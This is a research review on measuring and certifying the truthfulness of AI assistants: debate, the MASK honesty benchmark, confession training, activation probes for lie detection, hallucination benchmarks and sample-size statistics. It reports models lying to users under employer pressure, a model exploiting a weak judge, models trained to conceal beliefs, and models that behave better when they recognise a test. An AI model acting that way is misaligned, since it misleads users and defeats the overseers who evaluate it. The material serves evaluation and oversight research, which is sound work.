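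A certifier could use this approach for some medical claims by asking about trials that have not yet reported, such as whether grapefruit juice will raise the level of a new drug by more than a quarter. No developer could have trained its system on the answer. The main drawbacks are the delay and the number of questions needed. If a system gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, the system may still have been right to say 80%. The certifier would need around 140 independent forecasts of 80% to have a good chance of noticing that such events happen only 70% of the time. A measure such as the Brier score can combine forecasts at different levels of confidence, but it still needs many of them.

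Many claims are never tested this way. A patient who follows advice to avoid grapefruit juice will not learn what would have happened if they had drunk it. When an outcome is unclear, somebody also has to decide what happened, as in prediction markets. And a system could forecast honestly when it predicts that it will be scored, but still mislead people about things that nobody will check.

### Debate and critique

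The remaining approach uses AI to help people judge AI. In a debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Proponents hope that exposing a false argument is easier than defending one. For example, a patient might never think to ask how the body breaks down imatinib, but an opposing system could point out that grapefruit juice interferes with the process, and the patient could look that up.

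The largest recent study with human judges had mixed but encouraging results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Groups using a weighted vote improved more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

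Despite these gains, people who had read a debate still did only a little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. That accuracy may be enough to improve a model's training over many thousands of verdicts, but it is far too low for deciding whether a particular statement broke a standard.

Weaker AI judges mostly did not benefit from debate. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar models discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

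Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such uneven results. They used programming and logic problems with known solutions. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer improved the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five combinations of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two.

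The critic was better than the judge at spotting errors only in the successful combinations, where the judge also checked what the critic said. In the others, the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and nobody knows yet whether the pattern would hold for medical or political claims, which a judge can't check by running a program.

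Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Collaboration may work better than debate. In 10 of 12 conditions in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weak judges reached the right answer more often when two models worked together to resolve their differences than when they debated.

A critic may fail to recognise a falsehood, or may recognise it and not report it. If a developer uses one of its models to criticise its assistant, both may wrongly treat grapefruit juice as safe, and the judge will receive no objection. Before relying on a critic, a certifier could test it on answers with known errors, to see whether it finds more errors than the judge does alone and whether the judge checks its objections.

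## Can a test tell a lie from a mistake?

An assistant that calls grapefruit juice safe with imatinib may have the fact wrong, or may have it right and say otherwise. The negligent-falsehood standard treats both cases alike because it doesn't depend on motive. But Evans and colleagues expected that later, more complex standards might distinguish motivated falsehoods from random ones.

One reason to distinguish lies from mistakes is that lies can do more harm. Most random errors are either hard to believe or unimportant, but a system that lies for a purpose will choose falsehoods that people believe and act on. It could also tell pharmacists the truth and mislead only patients, who are less likely to notice. Two assistants that each make one false statement in 1,000 could therefore do very different amounts of damage.

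Whether a falsehood was a lie or a mistake also matters for sanctions. Evans and colleagues would hold the developer responsible if the system is not robustly truthful, and the company using it responsible if that company's instructions caused the falsehood. If an outside source misled the system, probably nobody should be penalised. Proof of a lie would also settle the question of negligence, because if the assistant knew the juice was unsafe, an AI system of the day could recognise the danger.

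To prove a lie, a test must establish what the system holds true and that it said something else:

| What the assistant holds true | What it tells the patient | Truthful? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The juice is unsafe | The juice is unsafe | Yes | Yes |
| The juice is unsafe | The juice is fine | No | No (a lie) |
| The juice is fine | The juice is fine | No | Yes (a mistake) |
| The juice is fine | The juice is unsafe | Yes | No |

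### Comparing answers with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, compare what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie. For imatinib, their procedure would run like this:

1. The evaluator chooses a proposition, "Grapefruit juice is safe for patients taking imatinib."
2. The evaluator asks the model a neutral question about it three separate times. If the answers agree, two related questions follow, such as whether grapefruit affects how the body breaks down the drug.
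3. In another conversation, the model has instructions to protect a juice company's sales, and a customer on imatinib asks about the juice.
4. A second model records whether each answer affirms the proposition, denies it or takes no clear position, and software compares the results.

If the neutral answers conflict, the evaluator concludes that the model has no belief on the matter and so did not lie. If they agree but contradict the answer given under pressure, the evaluator counts that answer as a lie, whichever answer is true. The benchmark does not test separately for an intention to mislead and relies on the scenarios to supply it.

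MASK has 1,500 examples, and people wrote all the pressure prompts. Among ten well-known models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on the smallest share of examples (26.6%) and Grok 2 on the largest (63%). Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also to lie more (0.60), a trend that an accuracy benchmark would have missed.

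Scores have risen a lot since. In September 2025, the best honesty score on Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, was 96.1%. The top score on a later version, Scale Labs' *MASK*, is 96.3%, within the margin of error of the earlier one. Part of the rise may be due to the test's age, since its writers designed the prompts to catch models from 2024.

The honesty score is the share of examples on which the model did not lie, so evasive answers and cases where the model has no stable belief also raise it. These make up about 25% to 35% of results, depending on the model. If the top model is in that range, it was openly honest on 61% to 71% of all examples and lied on 5% to 6% of the examples where it had a stable belief and took a clear position. A model that always evaded would score 100%, so a standard would need to limit evasion too.

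Some of the prompts are also more relevant to a standard than others. About half of those in the disinformation category ask the model to write something false, which deceives other people but not the user. In the largest category, the system prompt (the instructions a company gives its assistant) states a fact and encourages the model to tell the user something else. This is close to a shop assistant hiding a defect. These prompts also avoid most of the doubt about what the model believes, because the evaluator has given it the fact.

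When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. Automatic labelling is therefore too inaccurate to enforce a 1% cap or decide a single disputed case.

### Training a model to confess

Evaluators can also ask a model afterwards whether it lied. Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, using a follow-up question meant to take it out of the role it had been playing. The model's replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest.

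OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to report more honestly on its own answers. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking received a system message requesting a report, in which it had to list the instructions its answer should have followed, judge whether it had followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about. In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without getting the counts right, then admitted in the report that it had failed.

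During training, a separate model scored the report only for honesty, and that score had no effect on the reward for the original answer. OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare the report to an "anonymous tip line" that rewards a model for turning itself in and lets it keep what it gained from misbehaving. OpenAI also trained a model with a judge that was easy to fool. The model's answers increasingly exploited the judge's weaknesses, but its confessions became more accurate and eventually covered nearly all of its violations.

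Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without confessing in an average of 4.4% of answers. This figure is a share of all answers, including those with no violation, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. It would be 8.8% if the model broke its instructions in half of its answers, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them.

OpenAI found that when models failed to confess, almost all the cases came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed. A missing confession is therefore weak evidence that a statement was true. A confession is stronger evidence that the statement was false, but it doesn't prove a lie, because the model may have spotted the error only when it looked again. This distinction hardly matters under a negligence standard, because an assistant that can recognise on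 a second look that grapefruit juice is unsafe could feasibly have checked before answering.

OpenAI's reports cover whether the model followed its instructions, so a certifier would have to change the request. An assistant told to call the juice safe might truthfully report that it had complied. The certifier should ask the model whether each statement was true and what it had thought at the time. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept. Only a developer can train a model this way, so an outside evaluator would need the developer's cooperation.

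### Reading internal activity

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program trained on examples of honest and dishonest answers to turn some of these numbers into a single score. If the score passes a threshold, the probe flags the answer as a lie.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors at the UK AI Security Institute. Two are probes. The third looks for a pattern in the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions posed after its answer. The fourth is a separate model that reads the reasoning the tested model wrote before answering.

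They first used 31 models whose instructions told them to lie or to be honest about trivia. They then trained 13 models to hide something. One type treated every user as a woman and used feminine endings when translating the user's words into French, but if asked, it denied having any information about the user's gender. The table gives median results on these trained lies and on prompted lies by the models from which the 13 were built. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. AUROC here measures how well the scores separate lies from honest answers.

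| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the Apollo probe's AUROC held up much better than its balanced accuracy. This suggests that its threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, no longer suited these conversations. The model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only lies where the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

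A reported detection rate can also be wrong. The Apollo probe's designers reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2%. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and ten are lies. At the corrected rate, the probe would catch about seven of the lies and wrongly flag about 100 honest answers.

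Probes may also detect something other than lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, which responded both as a normal assistant and in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones well, but they could have done so by detecting which instructions the model had. When the researchers placed both answers after the same role-playing instructions, the AUROC of the "Did you lie?" probe on Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which is worse than guessing.

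Another of their tests compared a true answer that broke an instruction with a false answer that followed it. The instruction was to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answers were "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4, so they usually rated the false answer as more honest. The exception did badly on other tests. This is a serious fault in a standard, because such a probe might pass an assistant as honest when it called grapefruit juice safe on its employer's orders.

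Von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe using training examples that break the link between truth and obedience. It scored 0.98 on the role-playing test and 1.0 on the obedience test, which shows that better training data can remove a known fault. But unknown faults probably remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for misleading cues but only 0.17 on role-play.

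These results also don't show whether a probe can separate lies from mistakes, which is the comparison an adjudicator needs most. For both the trivia and the role-playing questions, the researchers kept only those that the model got right when it had no reason to lie, so the honest answers were also correct. The scores therefore show how well a probe separates lies from correct answers. To test it on mistakes, evaluators would need to include questions that a model consistently gets wrong under neutral questioning, which MASK already records.

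A newer approach translates activations into text, which Anthropic has trained Claude to do with a method called natural language autoencoders. A reader could check the translation for signs that the assistant had considered the danger of grapefruit before calling the juice fine. However, the translation could be wrong, because a model writes it.

Anthropic thinks such tools are becoming more urgent because its recent model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A monitor that reads only the written reasoning may therefore miss more. The interpretability team now focuses partly on catching misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. A standard should not use such tools to penalise anybody until tests have shown how often they miss lies and how often they raise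 false alarms.

### Whether a model has beliefs

All these methods assume that a model has beliefs, and critics doubt that this assumption is well defined. A model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words with no belief either way. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that researchers had trained to lie, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly contradicted. Role-play adds another difficulty, because the same model can speak as a climate scientist and then as a conspiracy theorist.

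Evaluators can reply with a working definition of belief. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's belief as whatever it says consistently when it is acting as a normal assistant and has no incentive to lie. Evans and colleagues would want a belief to predict what the system does in situations it handles competently. The French translations are evidence of this kind, because the model acted on a belief it denied having. The models trained to hide the user's gender acted on their belief in an average of 60% of new situations when built on Qwen 3.5, and 78% when built on the newer Qwen 3.6. An assistant would give similar evidence if it warned patients about grapefruit whenever it drew up a meal plan but called the juice fine when selling it.

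Answers also change with the wording of a question, so a model might give two different answers without lying. MASK therefore repeats its neutral question and adds related ones. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often, which suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve. A pressure prompt can also change what a model believes. If a prompt said that new trials had found grapefruit juice safe, a model that repeated the claim might be sincere, so Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that offered new evidence.

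A test can also look for lies without establishing what the system believes. Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. An evaluator could test for this by changing who benefits. Suppose an assistant falsely calls grapefruit juice safe in 2% of conversations when it works for a hospital, and in 40% when it works for a juice company. About 95% of its false statements for the company would be due to the change of employer. If the rate were 10% for both, the error would look like an ordinary mistake. The same method could show whether an assistant gives patients and pharmacists different answers. The method can't show whether a particular statement is a lie, and it fails if the system behaves differently when it detects a test.

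### Lies that nobody staged

Researchers train and test most detectors on lies they asked a model to tell, and lies it tells unasked may look different inside the model. *Did you lie?* also describes a circular problem in testing detectors. Researchers need examples that are certainly lies, but showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so they can test detectors only on lies that some method can uncover.

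A partial answer is to train a detector on one kind of lie and test it on others. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the detector is trained on examples from models instructed to deceive, then tested on examples that include models falsely denying that they know something when a user states a harmful purpose. Researchers can also study falsehoods that they did not create, as *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) does with censored Chinese models. Three of the more capable models had honesty scores below 30%. Two techniques for drawing out what they knew raised the scores notably, which suggests that many of the falsehoods were not mistakes.

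Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other auditing methods. An adjudicator could use a probe's alarm as a reason to examine an assistant more closely, for instance by changing who benefits from its answers, but the alarm on its own would not justify a heavier penalty.

### Systems trained into a false belief

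None of these methods would catch a sales assistant trained to believe whatever sells the product. Neutral questions, confessions and probes would all indicate that it sincerely believed grapefruit juice was safe, and it would give the same answer if it were told it worked for a different employer.

The best protection is to check the statement against pharmacological evidence first and use honesty tests only to learn why it was false. Evans and colleagues suggest that certifiers could also examine how a developer trained its system. If an earlier version gave the correct warning and later training on sales removed it, the developer would need to explain why.

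## How much testing shows that a system rarely says false things?

Suppose a standard allows an assistant at most one falsehood in every 1,000 answers about medicines. An assistant exactly at that limit would give 240 answers without a falsehood about four times in five. A certifier therefore needs a test long enough that such an assistant would rarely pass it.

### The rule of three

If a system's answers are independent and each has probability *p* of being false, the chance that *n* answers contain no falsehood is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

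- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

If a grader finds no falsehoods in 3,000 answers, the certifier can be 95% confident that the system's rate of false answers is below about one in 1,000. This is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators require it when a suspected side effect never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. In an AI test, thoroughness depends on the grader. If the grader catches only 90% of falsehoods, the certifier needs about 3,300 answers with none found to support the same conclusion.

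Some common ways of calculating error bars fail when a sample contains no errors. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that two of them, the ordinary bootstrap and Student's interval, can then give an interval of zero width, so ten correct answers would seem to prove that a system never says anything false.

A test that allows no errors also fails many good systems. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that when the limit is 1%, a system with a true rate of 0.5% passes only about 22% of the time. The same holds for a limit of one in 1,000. The certifier can be fairer by allowing a few errors, but then has to ask more questions to keep the same 95% confidence:

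| Falsehoods allowed | Answers needed (approx.) | Chance that a system with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 31% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% |

The certifier has to choose a row before the test begins. Otherwise it could keep adding questions until the assistant happened to pass. Repeated attempts cause the same problem. An assistant exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so a developer that could submit it ten times would have a 40% chance of getting it certified.

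### Related questions and separate domains

These numbers apply when errors are independent, but an assistant that is wrong about grapefruit juice and imatinib is probably more likely to be wrong about grapefruit juice and a similar drug. If questions come in groups of *m* and the correlation between errors within a group is *ρ*, the certifier needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many answers.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation on groups of four similar questions. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.20 for the 12 best models. With groups like these, the certifier would need 3,800 to 4,800 clean answers instead of 3,000.

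Asking the same question again usually adds even less evidence. If an assistant always gives the same answer to a given question, asking 300 questions ten times each provides only as much evidence as asking each one once. That can show that the rate of false answers is below one in 100, but not that it is below one in 1,000.

A low overall rate can hide a high rate in one domain. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000 in each of six domains, a certifier needs 3,000 clean answers in each, or 18,000 in all. That is enough for a single certificate that requires the assistant to pass in every domain. If each domain has its own certificate, there are six chances to award one wrongly, and an assistant exactly at the limit in all six would wrongly earn at least one about 26% of the time. Getting that down to 5% takes about 4,800 clean answers per domain. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen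 probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same need for a correction in fields such as reliability engineering, where many kinds of failure are possible and most never appear in the data.

The current version of AA-Omniscience has only about 71 questions per topic. Even if a model made no errors on a topic's questions, its true error rate on that topic could be as high as 4%.

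### Do the questions resemble real use?

A test that finds no errors puts an upper limit on the error rate only for the kinds of questions it contains. If one patient question in 10,000 is about grapefruit, a random sample of 3,000 real questions will probably contain none. A certifier could include more questions about dangerous subjects, then weight the results by how often patients ask about each subject. It should also report the results for dangerous subjects separately, because errors on them barely affect the weighted average.

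Even well-chosen questions stop being useful if the developer has trained the model on them. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web and many benchmarks are published there. A contaminated model may recite the right answer about imatinib and still be wrong about a similar drug that wasn't in the test.

Filtering test questions out of the training data helps only partly. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, reviews earlier work in which paraphrased or translated questions got past the usual filters. A fairly small model trained on these questions matched GPT-4 on the leaked benchmarks. Roig also cites evidence of contamination in TruthfulQA.

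One defence is to keep the questions private. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience. The correlation was 0.991, and scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones.

The comparison rules out a large and widespread advantage from memorising the public questions, since many models would then have scored higher on them. But Artificial Analysis made the comparison when it launched the new version, after removing the 600 questions published with the old one. The public questions were therefore probably new, which would mean the models had no chance to train on them. If so, the result mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. This is still useful, because if a later model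 does much better on the public set, contamination is a likely reason.

The comparison also can't rule out an advantage for a few models. If the scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a model's two scores would still typically differ by about three points, even with a correlation of 0.991. The comparison wouldn't reveal a leak of the private questions either, because a leak would raise both scores. A tester usually has to send private questions to the developer's servers to get answers, so secrecy depends partly on the developer not keeping them.

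A certifier can avoid this problem by using new questions each time. But having people write thousands of them and establish the right answers is expensive, and having a model do it is unreliable.

### RIKER and its invented documents

Roig's method, RIKER, avoids this problem by inventing the facts first. Software fills a database with made-up people, properties and companies, then uses templates to turn the data into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same sales agent can appear in all three, so some questions require combining several documents. The software also generates the questions and looks up the answers in the database. No person or model has to decide what is true, and grading follows fixed rules.

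Some questions ask about people who are not in the documents, or about details that a document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The right response is to say that the information is missing. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions for which the model makes up an answer.

To check whether new documents give consistent results, Roig generated four collections with the same settings. The overall accuracy of the two best models tested on all four varied by 1.5 percentage points, while a much weaker model's varied by 6.1. A certifier could therefore generate new documents for every test without changing the pass mark much, but a variation of 1.5 points is too large to enforce a limit of one in 1,000.

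The first RIKER study also shows that a small test with no errors can be misleading. GLM-4.5 had a fabrication rate of zero on the shortest collection, which the paper called "perfect hallucination resistance". But that collection had only about 11 questions that tested for fabrication, and the model answered each one eight times. If its answers never varied between repeats, the true rate could have been as high as 24%. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), a larger study, found a rate of 1.19% for the same model at its best setting.

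The larger study tested 35 models whose developers had released them for anyone to run. The table gives the lowest fabrication rate that some of them achieved at any setting, by the length of the documents in tokens:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
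| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | Not tested |

The median model made up answers to about a quarter of these questions even at the shortest length. At 200,000 tokens, every model made up answers to at least 10% of them, but only 11 models were tested at that length. GLM 4.5 was left out because it can't process such long texts. A certifier who tested GLM 4.6 on a short leaflet would learn very little about how it handles a patient's full medical record.

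A model can be good at finding facts and still make up answers. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions whose answer was in a single document, but it made up answers to half of the questions that the documents didn't answer. A test for a medical assistant should therefore include questions that its documents don't answer, such as one about a herbal tea that the imatinib leaflet doesn't mention.

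Roig also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. People often set it to zero, hoping to get more factual answers. Zero gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. One of the three higher settings gave the least fabrication in 53% of them, and Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. That doesn't follow, because one of those three settings would do best about 75% of the time if temperature made no difference.

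Changing the temperature mostly made little difference to accuracy, typically about two percentage points at the shortest document length. It had a clearer effect on how often answers never ended. On the longest documents, this happened in 2.59% of GLM 4.7's answers at temperature zero and 0.05% at the highest setting. A certifier should test the assistant at the temperature its users will get.

These rates describe models available in late 2025, and the study did not include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. RIKER also measures whether a model sticks to the documents it is given, not its medical knowledge. Roig describes success on RIKER as necessary, since a system that can't extract facts from simple invented documents will also fail on real ones, but not sufficient.

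### Right once and right every time

A patient who asks about "Glivec", a brand name for imatinib, should get the same warning as one who asks about imatinib. Kelly and colleagues at Google built Humanity's First Exam to test this kind of consistency. It has 136 groups of four questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Within a group, the names, layout or other details change but the task stays the same.

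Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure.

Small differences on a single try became large ones:

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right |
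|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If errors were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because most of its errors were on a few questions that it usually got wrong every time. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any error had errors on only one of the four questions. So a certifier with a fixed budget would usually learn more from asking a question in several ways than from repeating the same wording.

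The 86% does not estimate reliability in everyday use, because the benchmark includes only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong. Misread images also caused 73% of the wrong answers. On text alone, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure. The benchmark also counts refusals as failures, which a truthfulness standard would not. Excluding refusals and other missing answers would raise Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63.0% to 67.4%.

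Scores also depended on how much reasoning a model did before answering. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% at its high reasoning setting and 63.1% at its low one. If a developer sells the model at the low setting, the certifier has to test it at that setting.

### Searching for the worst answer

Random questions may miss a rare falsehood that could kill someone, so a certifier also needs adversarial search. A person or another model writes a question, sees how the assistant responds, and rewrites the question to make a dangerous answer more likely. The tester might ask in another language, add a false premise ("My doctor said grapefruit is fine, so how much can I drink?") or give the assistant instructions from a juice company.

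A single success proves that the assistant can state the falsehood. The share of attempts that succeed is weak evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use, because patients don't write questions this way. A failed search is also hard to interpret, because a more skilled searcher might have succeeded and the rule of three does not apply to questions that are not a random sample. A certifier can at least report how many attempts it made and what access it had. It could also train a copy of the assistant to state a known falsehood in rare circumstances and see whether the search finds it.

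A certifier can use follow-up questions to test Evans and colleagues' weaker requirement, that a system never lie to cover up an earlier mistake. After a false answer, the certifier asks about the facts behind it and then whether the answer was right. The system passes if it withdraws the answer and fails if it invents a reason to defend it. The certifier should also challenge correct answers, because a system that gives in to every challenge would otherwise pass.

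To show that an assistant defends fewer than one in ten of its natural errors, a certifier needs about 29 such errors with none defended. An assistant that is wrong once in 1,000 answers would have to give about 29,000 answers to produce them. Inserting a false answer into the conversation as if the assistant had written it requires fewer answers, but the assistant may disown a planted error more readily than one it made.

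### Systems that recognise a test

All this testing assumes that an assistant behaves the same way with a certifier as with a patient. Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have found that leading models can often distinguish test conversations from real ones. Some models write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, and some behave better when they write this. In some experiments, misbehaviour became more common when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with suspecting a test.

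Most of this evidence comes from staged scenarios about deception or sabotage, so the effect on ordinary factual errors is less clear. An assistant that doesn't know about grapefruit can't get the answer right just by recognising a test, but it might abstain more often, check its answer more carefully or stop promoting a product.

Some defences against contamination could make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Documents generated from templates may look artificial, and so may 3,000 short questions in the same format. Questions copied from real conversations, with the users' consent, would be harder to spot. A certifier could also ask the model to sort test conversations from real ones. If the model does no better than chance, it probably isn't adapting to the test, unless it is hiding the ability.

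The most direct check is to compare error rates in tests and in real use, but this needs even more data than certification. If an assistant stated one falsehood per 1,000 answers in tests and two per 1,000 with patients, a certifier would need about 23,500 answers from each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

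## How can outsiders check the system that people actually use?

A certificate describes the version of a system the certifier tested. At any time afterwards, the company can change the model, its instructions or its search tool without changing the product name. Outsiders can question the live product and check its answers, or look for technical evidence that it is still the certified system.

### Full Fact's daily questions

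Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, covers ten weeks in which the British fact-checking charity put the same questions to leading AI models every day. The 22 questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff compared the replies with benchmark answers and scored them by hand on five criteria:

- **Factuality:** the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
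- **Transparency:** the answer cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- **Timeliness:** the information is current, and the model recognises when its knowledge may be out of date.
- **Consistency:** the model gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
- **Civic responsibility:** answers about democratic questions are balanced and do not amplify misinformation.

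Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions. But some models presented old policies or figures as current, and several described rules from one of the UK's nations as if they applied in all four. Models also cited sources unevenly, and one failed to give a coherent answer.

Asking a model the same 22 questions every day can show when an answer changed. But a model that answered them all correctly every day could still be wrong on up to about 13% of similar questions.

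An earlier trial by Full Fact shows how quickly answers can change. From February 2026, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about claims they were checking, just before publishing each article and again afterwards. In five months they found 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real, then corrected themselves once the fact check was online. Other errors persisted. The charity did not say how many answers it had checked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate.

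OpenAI and Google objected that the reporters had used an application programming interface (API), the channel through which other software uses a model, instead of the consumer product. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when retested. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it, when many of the fact checks were already online, so the results don't show how the website would have answered earlier. Full Fact replied that it can't tell which version people get in apps or online.

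### The broadcasters' study

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, avoided this objection by testing the free consumer products. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions drawn from audiences' real searches. A total of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

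They found at least one significant issue, such as an inaccuracy that could materially mislead a reader, in 45% of answers. If minor issues count too, the figure is 81%. These are the rates of significant issues by type, most of them calculated from the study's published counts:

| Significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
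| Factual accuracy | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Missing context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Any type | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |

The study's headline figure for accuracy is 20% because it also includes misquotations. Gemini was by far the worst assistant overall but had the lowest rate of serious factual errors. Its lead over Perplexity on that measure could be due to chance. A truthfulness standard based on the overall figure would penalize Gemini mostly for poor citations.

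The test also differed from ordinary use. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Many broadcasters that normally block AI assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. People asking the same questions on another day might therefore have received answers based on other sources. By 16 October, a few days before publication, ChatGPT's default model had changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

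### NewsGuard and the effect of fewer refusals

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are spreading online. For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten such claims and write three prompts about each. One prompt is neutral, another assumes the claim is true, and the third is written to elicit misinformation. The analysts then record whether the chatbot debunked the claim, repeated it or gave no useful response.

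NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025, when chatbots had begun to search the web and had stopped declining to answer:

| Result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| No response | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False share of the answers given | 26% | 35% |

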